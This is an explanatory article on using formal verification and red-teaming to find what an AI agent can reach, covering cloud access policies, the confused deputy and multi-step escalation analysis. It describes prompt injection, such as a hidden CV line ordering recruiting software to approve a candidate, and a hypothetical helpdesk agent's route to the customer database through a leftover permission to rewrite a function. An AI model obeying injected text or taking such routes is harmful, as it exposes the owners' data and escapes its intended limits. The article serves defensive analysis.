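# Formal verification and red-teaming as ways to find out what an AI agent can reach

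## What does it mean to say that an AI agent can reach something?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions in other computer systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and look into security alerts. Each of these jobs requires some kind of access, such as to files, a payment system, a database or the open internet. Engineers have two main ways to find out how far an agent's access goes. They can calculate it from the rules and settings around the agent, which is a use of formal verification, or they can attack the running agent and see what happens, which is called red-teaming. The results are not interchangeable, because "can reach" has more than one meaning.

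### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, calls it an agent when it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file. An ordinary program around it, the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the language model receives next. The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping condition. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same cycle and includes gathering further material along the way, from whatever sources the instructions lead to.

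Gathering input matters for access because a web page that the agent opens at step three becomes part of the input for step four, whoever wrote it. The harness, not the language model, contacts other systems, and it usually sends a credential with the request.

### Who may do what

A company that uses cloud computing rents storage, databases and processing time in a provider's data centres, and controls them by sending requests over the network. The provider must decide whether to carry out each request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this with a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM), and describes the procedure in *How IAM works*.

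A request comes from an identity called a principal, which can be a human user, an application, or a role that a program or person takes on to do a job. The sender proves its claim to that identity with a credential, such as a password, key or token. The request also specifies an action (read, delete, launch) and a resource, such as a particular file or database, and it includes context such as the sender's network address and the time.

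IAM then looks up the policies that apply. A policy is a machine-readable rule stating which principals may take which actions on which resources, and when. For example, a policy might let a certain role read the files in one bucket (a named store for files), but only after a certain date. By default, AWS refuses nearly every request. A policy can allow a request, but an explicit "deny" in any applicable policy overrides every "allow". If an organisation has set outer limits on the whole account, those must allow the request too. A single document is therefore not enough to determine what a principal can access.

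These checks establish that the credential is valid and the action is allowed, but not what the sender wants or, with some credentials, who the sender is. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that any person or program that obtains a static key or a bearer token can use it, and that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

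What an agent can reach also depends on network paths, which are separate from permissions. Firewalls and routing rules control which machines can open connections to which addresses. If a policy allows an agent to read a database but no network path leads there, the agent cannot use the permission. The reverse case, a network path without a permission, is easier to overlook. A program that can send a web request to any address can put data in that request, and it needs no permission from the cloud account at the receiving end.

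### Permission, authority and likely behaviour

The question of what an agent can reach therefore divides into three: what it may do directly with its own credentials, what it could bring about in several steps or through other programs, and what it is likely to do.

Anyone who collects all the policies and network settings can work out what an agent can access directly. Many organisations make little use of them for this purpose. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which made it the least chosen option.

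Even a complete list of what an agent can access directly would leave out a good deal of what it can reach. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the things it can access directly. Its authority covers the effects it may cause, either through its own permissions or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read a password file and a program called Bob does not. But Alice may send messages to Bob, and if Alice's code copies the text of the file into those messages, Bob has authority to read it. This breaks no rule, and it would not show up in a list of Bob's permissions.

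Bob's authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behaviour. Anyone with access to the settings can look up the permissions, but an exact answer would also require knowing what every program between Bob and the file will do. Miller and Shapiro describe how to compute an outer bound from the permissions alone, by assuming that every program might do anything it is permitted to do. If no path to the file exists even under that assumption, Bob cannot reach it. If a path does exist, he might be able to. An analyst who knows how some of the programs behave can tighten the bound and rule out access in some of the uncertain cases.

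Miller and Shapiro argue that security research relied too heavily on the worst case. They say that thirty years of formal work in effect treated all programs as hostile, and so overlooked programs whose purpose is to restrict access, such as one that stands in front of a file and responds only to read requests. Their criticism applies to the small, fixed programs around an AI agent, such as a payment tool that rejects large amounts. An analyst can inspect these programs and take into account what they block, but can't assume that the language model will block anything, because its output varies with the text it receives.

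An agent's reach set is everything it could read, change or contact in one or more steps, whatever the language model outputs along the way. It describes the agent's authority without assuming anything about how the agent will behave. The definition is somewhat idealised, because Miller and Shapiro count only overt effects and set aside covert channels, meaning leaks by means the system's designers never intended for communication. Permission and authority were also informal notions at first. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both for a small programming language.

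Permissions determine very little about what an agent is likely to do, which is a question of how often it takes each action. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. With that same permission, the agent might summarise meeting notes or pull out password-reset links, depending on the text it has taken in.

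For ordinary software, past behaviour is a fair guide to how much access a program needs. AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role* describes a tool that goes through the activity logs of a function (a small program that the provider runs on demand) and drafts a policy containing only the permissions the function used. This suits a program that does the same job every night, but an agent's logs cover only the tasks that happened to come up. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish "least privilege", the minimum access a job requires, for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. NIST's blog post warns that agents may try several routes to a goal, and may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access.

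### The confused deputy

Alice passes the file on because her code tells her to, as it were. Authority can also leak through a program that nobody meant as a go-between. In 1988 Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (He calls it "nearly true", with inessential details changed.)

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory that also held the billing records. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to files in that directory.

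Hardy argues that the fault arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the staff who licensed it, and could not specify which it was using for each file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A "deputy" here is a program that acts for others while holding powers of its own. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the user had authority over the billing file without permission to write to it.

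Tymshare's first repair let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names, as text, to the copying program, which must then have all of the user's file access to open whatever the names refer to. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files first, and the copying program needs access only to those two.

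AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a cloud version of the problem. A customer hires an outside firm, Example Corp, to monitor spending, and sets up a role that Example Corp can take on in the customer's account. The role's identifier is not secret, so another client of Example Corp can learn or guess it and submit it as its own. Example Corp then accesses the first customer's account on the other client's behalf. To prevent this, Example Corp gives every client a unique number and includes it whenever it acts for that client, and the role's policy refuses requests that carry any other number. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

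Agents are much like Hardy's compiler. They receive file names, addresses and account numbers as text, some of it from strangers, and act on them with their owner's credentials. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input, often in a document or a web page, that makes the agent follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who could hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. He regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model handles instructions and data as one stream of text, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully separate the two. If he is right, it is prudent to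 estimate the damage from an injection as he recommends, by asking for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which is nearly the same as asking for the reach set.

### Calculating reach and attacking the agent

Formal verification means using mathematical proof to show that a system has the properties its designers want, which is roughly the definition in NIST's glossary entry *formal verification*. The proof is about a formal model, a mathematical description of the system's rules and configuration. According to IEEE's overview *Formal verification*, testing examines a finite number of runs, whereas verification covers all possible behaviours within the formal model's assumptions. For an agent's access, the question is whether any permitted sequence of actions leads from the agent's principal to some target, such as a customer database. Analysts take a snapshot,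 a copy of the policies and settings at one moment, translate it into a formal model and use software to search for such a sequence, in some tools with a logic solver. This is static reachability analysis, which sends no requests and never starts the agent. An analysis is sound if it misses no access that its formal model permits. The analysis treats the language model only as a source of arbitrary requests, so a proof of this kind is entirely about the agent's surroundings.

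Red-teaming looks for a sequence that works in practice. NIST's *red team* entry, in the same glossary, describes a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, to improve its defences by showing what successful attacks do. With an agent, the team attacks the running system with its owner's consent, for instance by planting instructions in documents that the agent will read, and records what the agent then does. A successful attack shows that the route existed, because the agent took it. Failures are harder to interpret, because the route may not exist or the language model may just not have produced the necessary requests on that occasion.

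### The helpdesk agent

A hypothetical online shop runs a helpdesk agent in a cloud account. The agent acts under its own role, the helpdesk role, which can read support tickets stored as files in a storage bucket. Any customer can write a ticket. The agent can use a refund tool to pay customers back, up to a fixed limit per refund. It can also send web requests, and the network settings allow them to go to any host because the shop's engineers never drew up a list of approved sites.

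The shop also has a reporting function, which compiles sales figures. Months ago, during a test, someone gave the helpdesk role permission to change this function's code and to run it, and nobody removed the permission. The function runs under a second role, the reporting role, which can read the customer database. The helpdesk role has no permission on that database. Both the function's separate role and the leftover permission are realistic. On AWS, a function automatically takes on its assigned role whenever something invokes it. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of more than 60 privilege escalation paths in AWS, which are sequences of permitted actions by which a principal gains access that nobody gave it directly. One of these paths combines permission to update a function's code with permission to invoke the function.

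The agent also holds a long-lived token for an outside parcel carrier's systems so that it can look up deliveries. According to NIST's blog post, giving an agent such a token is often the fastest way to get it working. The carrier issued the token and decides what it permits, and the shop's cloud account has no record of those permissions.

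## How can access be checked without running the agent?

To find out whether the helpdesk agent's role may read the customer database, the shop's engineers could send a request under that role and see whether AWS refuses it. A refusal would only show that AWS blocks that one request, sent from that network address at that time of day. Policies can depend on these details and on the exact text of a file name, so there are too many possible requests to test each one. A static analysis treats the details as variables and checks whether the policies would allow the request for any combination of values.

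### From a policy to a formula

The analysis relies on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values would make a logical formula over strings, numbers and bit patterns true. If the formula describes a word that begins with "cat" and ends with "dog", the solver can return "catdog". If it describes a two-letter word that begins with "cat", the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This result proves that no such word exists, and the solver reaches it without trying every possible word one by one.

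In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS policies into formulas of this kind. An AWS policy is a list of statements, each of which either allows or denies something. A statement matches a request if the request's principal, action and resource are all among those it lists and every condition it sets holds. With A1, A2 and so on for the allow statements, and D1, D2 and so on for the deny statements, the whole policy becomes:

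```
allowed = (A1 or A2 or ...) and not (D1 or D2 or ...)
```

The order of the statements doesn't matter. The formula also needs no separate term for AWS's default denial, because it is already false for any request that matches no allow statement.

Much of the translation concerns text patterns. Policy authors write `*` for any run of characters and `?` for exactly one character. Zelkova turns `cs2*/Exam*` into "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam", which a solver handles quickly. The formula for `ab*bc` must also exclude the string "abc", which starts with ab and ends with bc but doesn't match the pattern. Patterns with a question mark, or with more than two asterisks, need regular expressions, which take the solver more work. Network addresses are easier to translate. Zelkova treats an address as 32 bits and compares only the bits that the policy counts as significant, which is enough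 to prove that every address in the range 11.22.33.0/24 also lies in 11.22.0.0/16.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if Y allows every request that X allows. In logical terms, this means that "X implies Y" is valid, or true for every request. A solver can check this by searching for a request that X allows and Y does not. If there is none, the implication is valid.

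Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course, cs240, that keeps an exam and its answers in a storage bucket. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants ("tas") read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course's folder, except that students may not read the answers. As formulas over an unknown principal p, action a and resource r, the two policies are:

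```
X = (p = students and a = getObject and r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
    or (p = tas and a = getObject
        and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y = (a = getObject and r matches cs240/*)
    and not (p = students and a = getObject and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

X allows only three requests: a student reading the exam, an assistant reading the exam and an assistant reading the answers. All three are for files in the folder, and none is a student's request for the answers, so Y allows them too and "X implies Y" is valid.

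Y does not imply X, because Y lets a student read any other file in the folder, such as a class roster. Y also doesn't limit who "everybody" is. The exception covers only students, so a stranger on the internet may read the answers, and presumably so may a student who sends the request without logging in.

Users can also write the property they want to check as a policy. If the university wants files in the bucket to be readable only from its private network, an administrator can write a boundary policy that allows reading from that network and every other action from anywhere. The property holds if the boundary policy allows every request that the real policy allows. If it doesn't, the solver has found a request, allowed by the real policy, to read a file from outside the network, since the boundary policy refuses nothing else. The shop could do the same with a boundary policy that lets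 the helpdesk role do everything except read the customer database.

The approach is most useful where a policy is easy to misread. The Zelkova paper gives the example of a message queue, a service that holds messages from one program until another collects them. The queue's policy allows anybody to send a message if it comes from a source named `mytopic`. With the operator `ArnEquals`, the condition means "the request names a source, and that source is mytopic". With `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, it means "if the request names a source, that source is mytopic". A request that names no source satisfies the second version, so anybody can write to the queue. A checker that flags every policy open to "anybody" would raise a false alarm on the safe version, and one that accepts any policy with a condition attached would pass the dangerous version. Zelkova classifies both correctly because its formula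 for the second version is an implication, which is true whenever its "if" part is false.

Sometimes Zelkova returns "unknown", either because a policy contains a construct that it cannot translate or because no solver finishes in time. The request in question may then still exist, so treating the result as a pass gives up the guarantee. Some timeouts are expected, because the problem is PSPACE-complete when both wildcards are allowed, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, although a person can see fairly quickly that none does. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers in parallel, including an in-house one for such patterns, and takes the first answer. On a million randomly chosen questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

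AWS runs Zelkova on its customers' policies through IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the service reports possible outside access in the rare cases where it cannot fully determine whether a policy allows it, so that any mistake is a false alarm rather than access that goes unreported.

### Several policies at once

Several policies can apply to one request: the role's own policy, the bucket's policy on who may use it, and the organisation's outer limits. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that running Zelkova on each policy separately and combining the answers gives wrong results.

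In the example, a role called Ace in account 111 sends a request to read a file in a bucket called Photo, which belongs to account 222. The example covers three combinations of policies.

| | Photo bucket's policy | Ace's own policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | allows account 111 | none | refuse |
| Case B | none | allows reading Photo | refuse |
| Case C | allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | allow |

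In both Case B and Case C, separate checks of the two policies show that Ace's own policy allows the request and the bucket's policy does not. The bucket's policy fails this check in Case C because it names account 111 and never mentions Ace. AWS refuses the request in Case B but allows it in Case C, so no rule based only on the two separate answers can get both cases right. The obvious rule, that both policies must allow the request, would wrongly report the bucket in Case C as closed.

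The missing piece is delegation. When the bucket's owner allows account 111, the owner is trusting that account's administrator to decide which of its roles may use the access. Ace's own policy passes the access on. Barnett and colleagues capture this by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the whole account. For a request from another account, their simplified rule is:

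```
refuse if any of the evaluations finds an explicit deny; otherwise
allowed = (Ace's policy allows Ace)
          and (bucket policy allows Ace or bucket policy allows account 111)
```

In Case C the bucket's policy allows the account, though not Ace by name, so the second line of the condition is true and the request succeeds. In Case A the second line is also true, but the first fails because Ace has no policy of its own. A principal can only pass on access that it has, so an administrator in account 111 could not give Ace access to a bucket that account 222 had never shared. Within a single account, AWS usually needs an allow from only one of the two policies, which is another reason to read them together.

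A tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer implements this logic. It has a small language for describing how AWS combines policies, and it uses Zelkova for each individual policy within the larger formula. The solver then works on the combined formula, and the user can leave the principal, action and resource as unknowns. Of a million randomly chosen requests, half took 182 milliseconds or less and 99% took 349 milliseconds or less. These timings, like Zelkova's, come from AWS's own engineers. One Amazon security team uses the tool to list every principal that can access highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records. Another team checks changes to organisation-wide limits before they take effect, looking for access that nobody should have and access that an application would lose.

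### Network paths

Solvers can check network paths in much the same way. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, a tool that does this without sending any packets. Tiros combines a specification, a snapshot and a query into one logical problem. The specification describes how AWS's network components behave in general, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. The snapshot lists one customer's machines, routes and firewall settings. The query might be whether the public internet can open a remote login (SSH) connection to any machine in the network.

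One version of the specification is written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules from which a program derives every consequence. It has more than 240 rules. Two of them define when one machine can reach another by SSH, possibly through machines in between:

```
canSshTunnel(A, B)  if  canSsh(A, B)
canSshTunnel(A, B)  if  canSshTunnel(A, C) and canSshTunnel(C, B)
```

The snapshot supplies facts, such as which subnet (a section of the network) a machine belongs to. If a web server connects directly to a second machine, and that machine connects directly to a database server, the program derives that someone on the web server can get to the database server. The second rule refers to itself, so it covers chains of any length. The same technique will be useful for chains of permissions.

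Another version of the specification uses an SMT solver and a symbolic packet, a packet header whose contents the solver can choose. In simplified form, the header has 8 bits for the protocol, 32 each for the source and destination addresses, and 16 each for the two ports, for a total of 104 bits, or about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers. Machines, subnets and gateways are points in a graph, and each link between them is open or closed depending on the header. For example, the link from a network interface with the address 10.0.0.5 to its subnet is open only if the packet's source address is 10.0.0.5. To check for SSH access from the internet, Tiros fixes the protocol to TCP and the destination port to 22, and the solver looks for a header that opens an unbroken path from the internet to any machine. If it cannot find one, no packet of that kind gets through under the specification.

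The early versions had limits on size. On artificial networks, the Datalog version could usually handle 10,000 machines but never managed 100,000. The SMT version usually managed 100,000, but on one type of network it took almost an hour for 10,000 machines, which the Datalog version solved in 81 seconds. The SMT version was slow there because it made a separate solver call for each distinct path, and that type of network had a vast number of them. Ordinary customers' networks were much easier. For 10,000 real snapshots from December 2018, the median time was 1.39 seconds with SMT and 5.1 seconds with Datalog.

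Since December 2020, AWS has sold Reachability Analyzer, a troubleshooting tool built on Tiros. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, explains that when no path exists, the tool looks for one that would work if the customer changed certain settings, and lists those settings. In a sample of 1,000 queries about unreachable destinations, it found a complete path of this kind for 63%, and in 60% of those only one setting had to change. The customers in the sample were probably trying to get connections to work, so these figures don't measure how fragile secure networks are. A security team could still use the feature to see how many mistakes it would take to open a closed path.

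### What the providers' tools check in 2026

IAM Access Analyzer includes several tools, only some of which prove anything about what access is possible. Its external access findings list resources, such as buckets and roles, whose policies allow access from outside the customer's account or organisation. Its internal access findings, which AWS added in June 2025, show which of the customer's own users and roles can access chosen resources, taking into account the role's policy, the resource's policy and the organisation's limits. Its unused access findings come only from activity records.

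The service can also compare a new version of a policy with the old one. AWS calls this a check for "new access", and it amounts to the implication test from the exam example, with the new policy as X and the old one as Y. If the shop had run it when someone gave the helpdesk role permission to change the reporting function's code, it would have flagged the change, but a person would still have had to realise why the permission mattered.

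According to AWS, the internal analysis supports six types of resource, including storage buckets and tables in DynamoDB, one of its database services. For RDS, its relational database service, the analysis covers saved snapshots of a database but not the live database. An organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles cannot use internal findings at all. After a policy changes, Access Analyzer may take 30 minutes to update its external findings, which is enough time for an agent to do a great deal. Some changes to organisation-wide limits may take up to a day to appear.

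Each Reachability Analyzer query checks whether a given source can reach a given destination over a given protocol and port. Bayless and colleagues call the underlying analysis complete for the features it supports, meaning that it will find a path if one exists, which is what soundness requires here. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists several unsupported features, including IPv6 addresses and firewall rules based on domain names. The domain name rules matter for agents because the obvious remedy for an agent that can contact any host is a list of approved sites, which is usually a list of domain names. If the shop's engineers enforced such a list with AWS's network firewall, Reachability Analyzer could not confirm that it worked and would show a message about an unsupported rule.

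AWS's policies control access to AWS's own services. For permissions inside an application, such as who may edit which support ticket, AWS created Cedar, an open-source policy language. Its designers left out loops and general regular expressions, partly to keep policies easy to analyse. AWS gives the example of a policy that lets users view and comment on resources they own. Written as a formula, the policy allows a request if the action is "view" or "comment" and the principal equals the resource's owner. To check whether a non-owner could ever view a resource, the analysis adds the requirement that the principal does not equal the owner. The two requirements contradict each other, so the solver, CVC5, can prove that no such request exists. The proof holds whatever name is in the owner field, but it doesn't cover a user who can change that field and then view the resource as its new owner.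 Cedar is now also used to write rules that control agents' access to tools.

Researchers have studied Microsoft's Azure much less. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, says Azure's own tools give security teams little help in finding out which actions a wildcard grants. He wrote a program that lists every action a wildcard matches and subtracts the exceptions, which is possible because Azure publishes a finite list of actions (15,481 at the time). For example, a role with all permissions on one directory service except reading and deleting expands to five actions. He also found that about half of Azure's actions could fall under a fairly innocent-looking wildcard that spans unrelated services. This method shows which actions a role includes, but not who holds the role or on which resources. For networks, Microsoft Research built SecGuru, which compares firewall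 and routing rules with an SMT solver, and Azure now offers customers a network verifier that checks reachability from configuration. Google Cloud's nearest equivalents are Policy Analyzer, which finds out who has access to what, and Connectivity Tests, which trace a simulated packet through the configured network.

The newest products are aimed directly at agents. In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to the rules an agent must follow, according to Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026). CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS warns in its documentation that the permission check covers only the agent runtime and gateway the customer names, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another gateway. AWS also announced separate identities for agents but, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS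 IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), had not yet explained how these fit with existing roles. Until it does, the role an agent runs under is still what needs to be analysed.

### Is a proof worth the trouble?

At the fwd:cloudsec conference in 2022, a UCLA student researcher who had helped build a simplified copy of Zelkova gave a talk called *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*. Its abstract describes formal guarantees for cloud permissions as "likely unnecessary for the problem space". It also points out that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that broad specifications are hard to write when the only available operation is comparing two policies. The speaker still encouraged the audience to adopt verification tools, while staying realistic about their value.

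Some of AWS's own evidence supports the objection. Backes and colleagues report that whenever Zelkova proved that no offending request existed, the simple parts of the formula were enough. Policies that need the specialised solver are rare. Parisel's program doesn't need a solver because it can list everything. A small company with a dozen simple policies might do nearly as well with a careful reader and a script that searches for asterisks.

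The Zelkova paper argues that scripts of this kind are unsound because they match the text of a policy and ignore part of its meaning. The message queue shows how one can fail. A provider that handles many millions of questions a day also meets rare cases constantly, and an attacker needs only one of them. A script is a reasonable way to find some mistakes, but "this role cannot read the database" is a claim about every possible request, and a search for known mistakes cannot establish it. Stedi, whose cloud platform runs on AWS, found it worth the effort to write its own encoding of part of the policy language to check whether its staff identities could read or write customers' resources. Solvers now answer most such questions in a fraction of a second, which weakens the case for relying on scripts.

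The point about specifications is harder to answer, because even a word like "public" needs a definition before a solver can work with it. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), Zelkova's definition includes a threshold, and a policy counts as public if it admits more than a certain number of IP addresses. That is a sensible choice, but a policy that admits slightly fewer addresses could pass even if strangers use all of them. CBINEWS quotes the analyst Frank Dickson making a similar remark about Greenlight, that mathematics can prove a rulebook is consistent with itself but can't prove it is right.

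### May the helpdesk role read the customer database?

Suppose the shop keeps its customer database as a DynamoDB table, which Access Analyzer's internal findings cover. Leaving aside the refund tool, the helpdesk role's policy has two allow statements. One lets the role read ticket files. The other, left over from the test, lets it change and run the reporting function. As a formula:

```
allowed = (p = helpdesk and a = GetObject and r matches tickets/*)
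          or (p = helpdesk
              and (a = UpdateFunctionCode or a = InvokeFunction)
              and r = reporting-function)
```

The engineers' question adds one requirement, that r is the customer table. The table is neither a ticket file nor the reporting function, so both halves of the formula are false whatever the action, the time or the sender's address. The formula must also include the table's own policy, which could grant access by itself within one account, but here that policy doesn't mention the helpdesk role. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. While these policies stay in place, no request under the helpdesk role can read the table, whatever a customer writes in a ticket or the language model outputs in response.

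The answer is no, which is correct, but the engineers asked only about requests that the helpdesk role makes itself. Under the same formula, the role can also replace the reporting function's code and then run it. The function runs under the reporting role, which can read every customer's record, so the helpdesk role can reach those records through the function.

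## How are routes of several steps found?

Finding the helpdesk agent's route through the reporting function requires working out what each permitted action gives the agent and what the agent can then do with it.

### Repeating until nothing new appears

The calculation keeps a list of what the agent holds: the principals it can act as, the files it can read, the code it can change and the addresses it can contact. The list starts with the agent's own credentials. In each round, a program goes through every action that these holdings permit and adds whatever the action yields. Permission to take on a role yields that role, for example, and the role brings its own permissions to the next round. The program stops after a round that adds nothing. With S0 for the credentials held at the start:

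```
step(S) = S, plus whatever the actions permitted to a holder of S yield
S1 = step(S0),  S2 = step(S1),  ...  until  step(Sn) = Sn
```

The last set is a fixed point, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged. It is also the least fixed point, the smallest such set that contains the starting credentials. Larger ones can exist. Suppose two roles may each take on the other, but nothing the agent holds leads to either. Adding both roles to the last set would give another fixed point, although the agent can't reach them. The calculation never includes these roles because it adds only what some action yields from what the set already contains.

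The calculation doesn't miss any route either, provided the rules cover every kind of step. The first action on a route needs only what is in S0, so its result is in S1. The second needs only what is in S1, so its result is in S2, and so on. The calculation must also end, because every round except the last adds at least one item. With 300 possible items, at most 300 rounds can add something.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) applied this method to networks of computers with known software bugs. Its tool had 24 rules written in Datalog, the language of if-then rules that Tiros also uses to describe networks. One rule lets an attacker who can run code on a machine contact every other machine that the firewalls let that machine contact. In a simulated attack, the tool derived a route from the internet to a project plan on a workstation. The attacker exploits a bug in the web server,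 and from there a bug in the file server. The file server holds the programs that the workstations run, so the attacker alters a program there and waits for a user to start it.

The tool helped the administrators of a real network with seven hundred users choose which bugs to repair. A scan had found four bugs on the workstations, but only one opened a route for an outsider. The other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted people had. The administrators patched the first bug and could leave the others, because patching them would have meant restarting machines that people were using. The analysis took less than a tenth of a second for that network and 15.8 seconds for an artificial one with 2,000 machines.

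### When an action can take access away

The method takes so little computation because Ou and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses existing access by gaining more. Items can therefore stay on the list once added, and the order of the attacker's steps makes no difference.

Shevrin and Margalit (2023) point out in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* that a principal in a cloud system can attach a policy that allows one thing and denies another, so a step can remove permissions as well as add them. An attacker might even give up some access first to gain more later.

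Suppose a role can switch itself between two policies. One lets it create functions, and the other lets it assign a powerful role to a function. Creating a function that runs under the powerful role requires both permissions at once, and the first role never has both. A calculation that adds each permission the role gains but never removes the ones it loses would record both permissions, one after the other, and report a route that doesn't exist.

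An exact analysis must track which permissions the attacker holds at the same time. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of settings.

The quick calculation is still useful as an outer bound, like the one Miller and Shapiro compute from permissions. It should never remove access from the list, and it should ignore a "deny" as soon as something on the list allows the agent to delete it. The list may then include things the agent can't reach, but it won't leave out anything the agent can reach under the rules. If the customer table isn't on the list, no route to it exists under those rules, and if it is, somebody should check that the steps work in order.

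### Is there always an answer?

An attacker may also be able to create new roles, which can then create others, so the list of possible items may be endless. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can determine in every such case whether an attacker can reach a given item.

They describe a system's permissions as a table with a row for every subject (a user or program) and a column for every object (such as a file). In one of their examples, Sam has created two files and given Joe some rights to them:

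| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a few simple operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

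The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape as a subject. One right stands for the symbol in the cell, another marks the machine's position and current state, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Commands carry out the machine's moves, and when the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always answer the safety question could therefore also predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state, which no program can do.

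The construction relies on creating subjects without limit. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable, meaning that some program always gets the answer. It is still PSPACE-complete, like the wildcard patterns that slowed Zelkova's solvers. According to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question is undecidable even for monotonic systems, which rule out deletions. The round-by-round calculation therefore needs both a limited set of principals and resources and actions that only add access.

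Another way out is to restrict the rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a system that researchers developed in response to the 1976 result. It draws permissions as arrows between subjects and objects, and allows only four kinds of change:

- Take: if A has a "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B holds.
- Grant: if A has a "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A holds.
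- Create: A can make a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: A can give up rights that it holds.

Suppose A has only a grant right over C, and C can read a file. A's right only lets it give rights to C, but A can still get the right to read the file if C cooperates. A creates an object D, with take and grant rights over it, and gives C the grant right over D. C then grants D the right to read the file, and A takes that right from D. Because C can pass rights to D and A can take them from D, it doesn't matter whether the original grant right ran from A to C or from C to A.

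When every node in the graph is a subject, A can obtain a right if some subject already holds it and a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects A to that holder. A program can check this in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, even though subjects may create new ones without limit. The test for graphs that include passive objects is more complicated but still takes linear time. Both tests consider the worst case, in which all subjects cooperate. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which no original holder of the right may grant it away. The thief must be able to obtain a take right over one of those holders.

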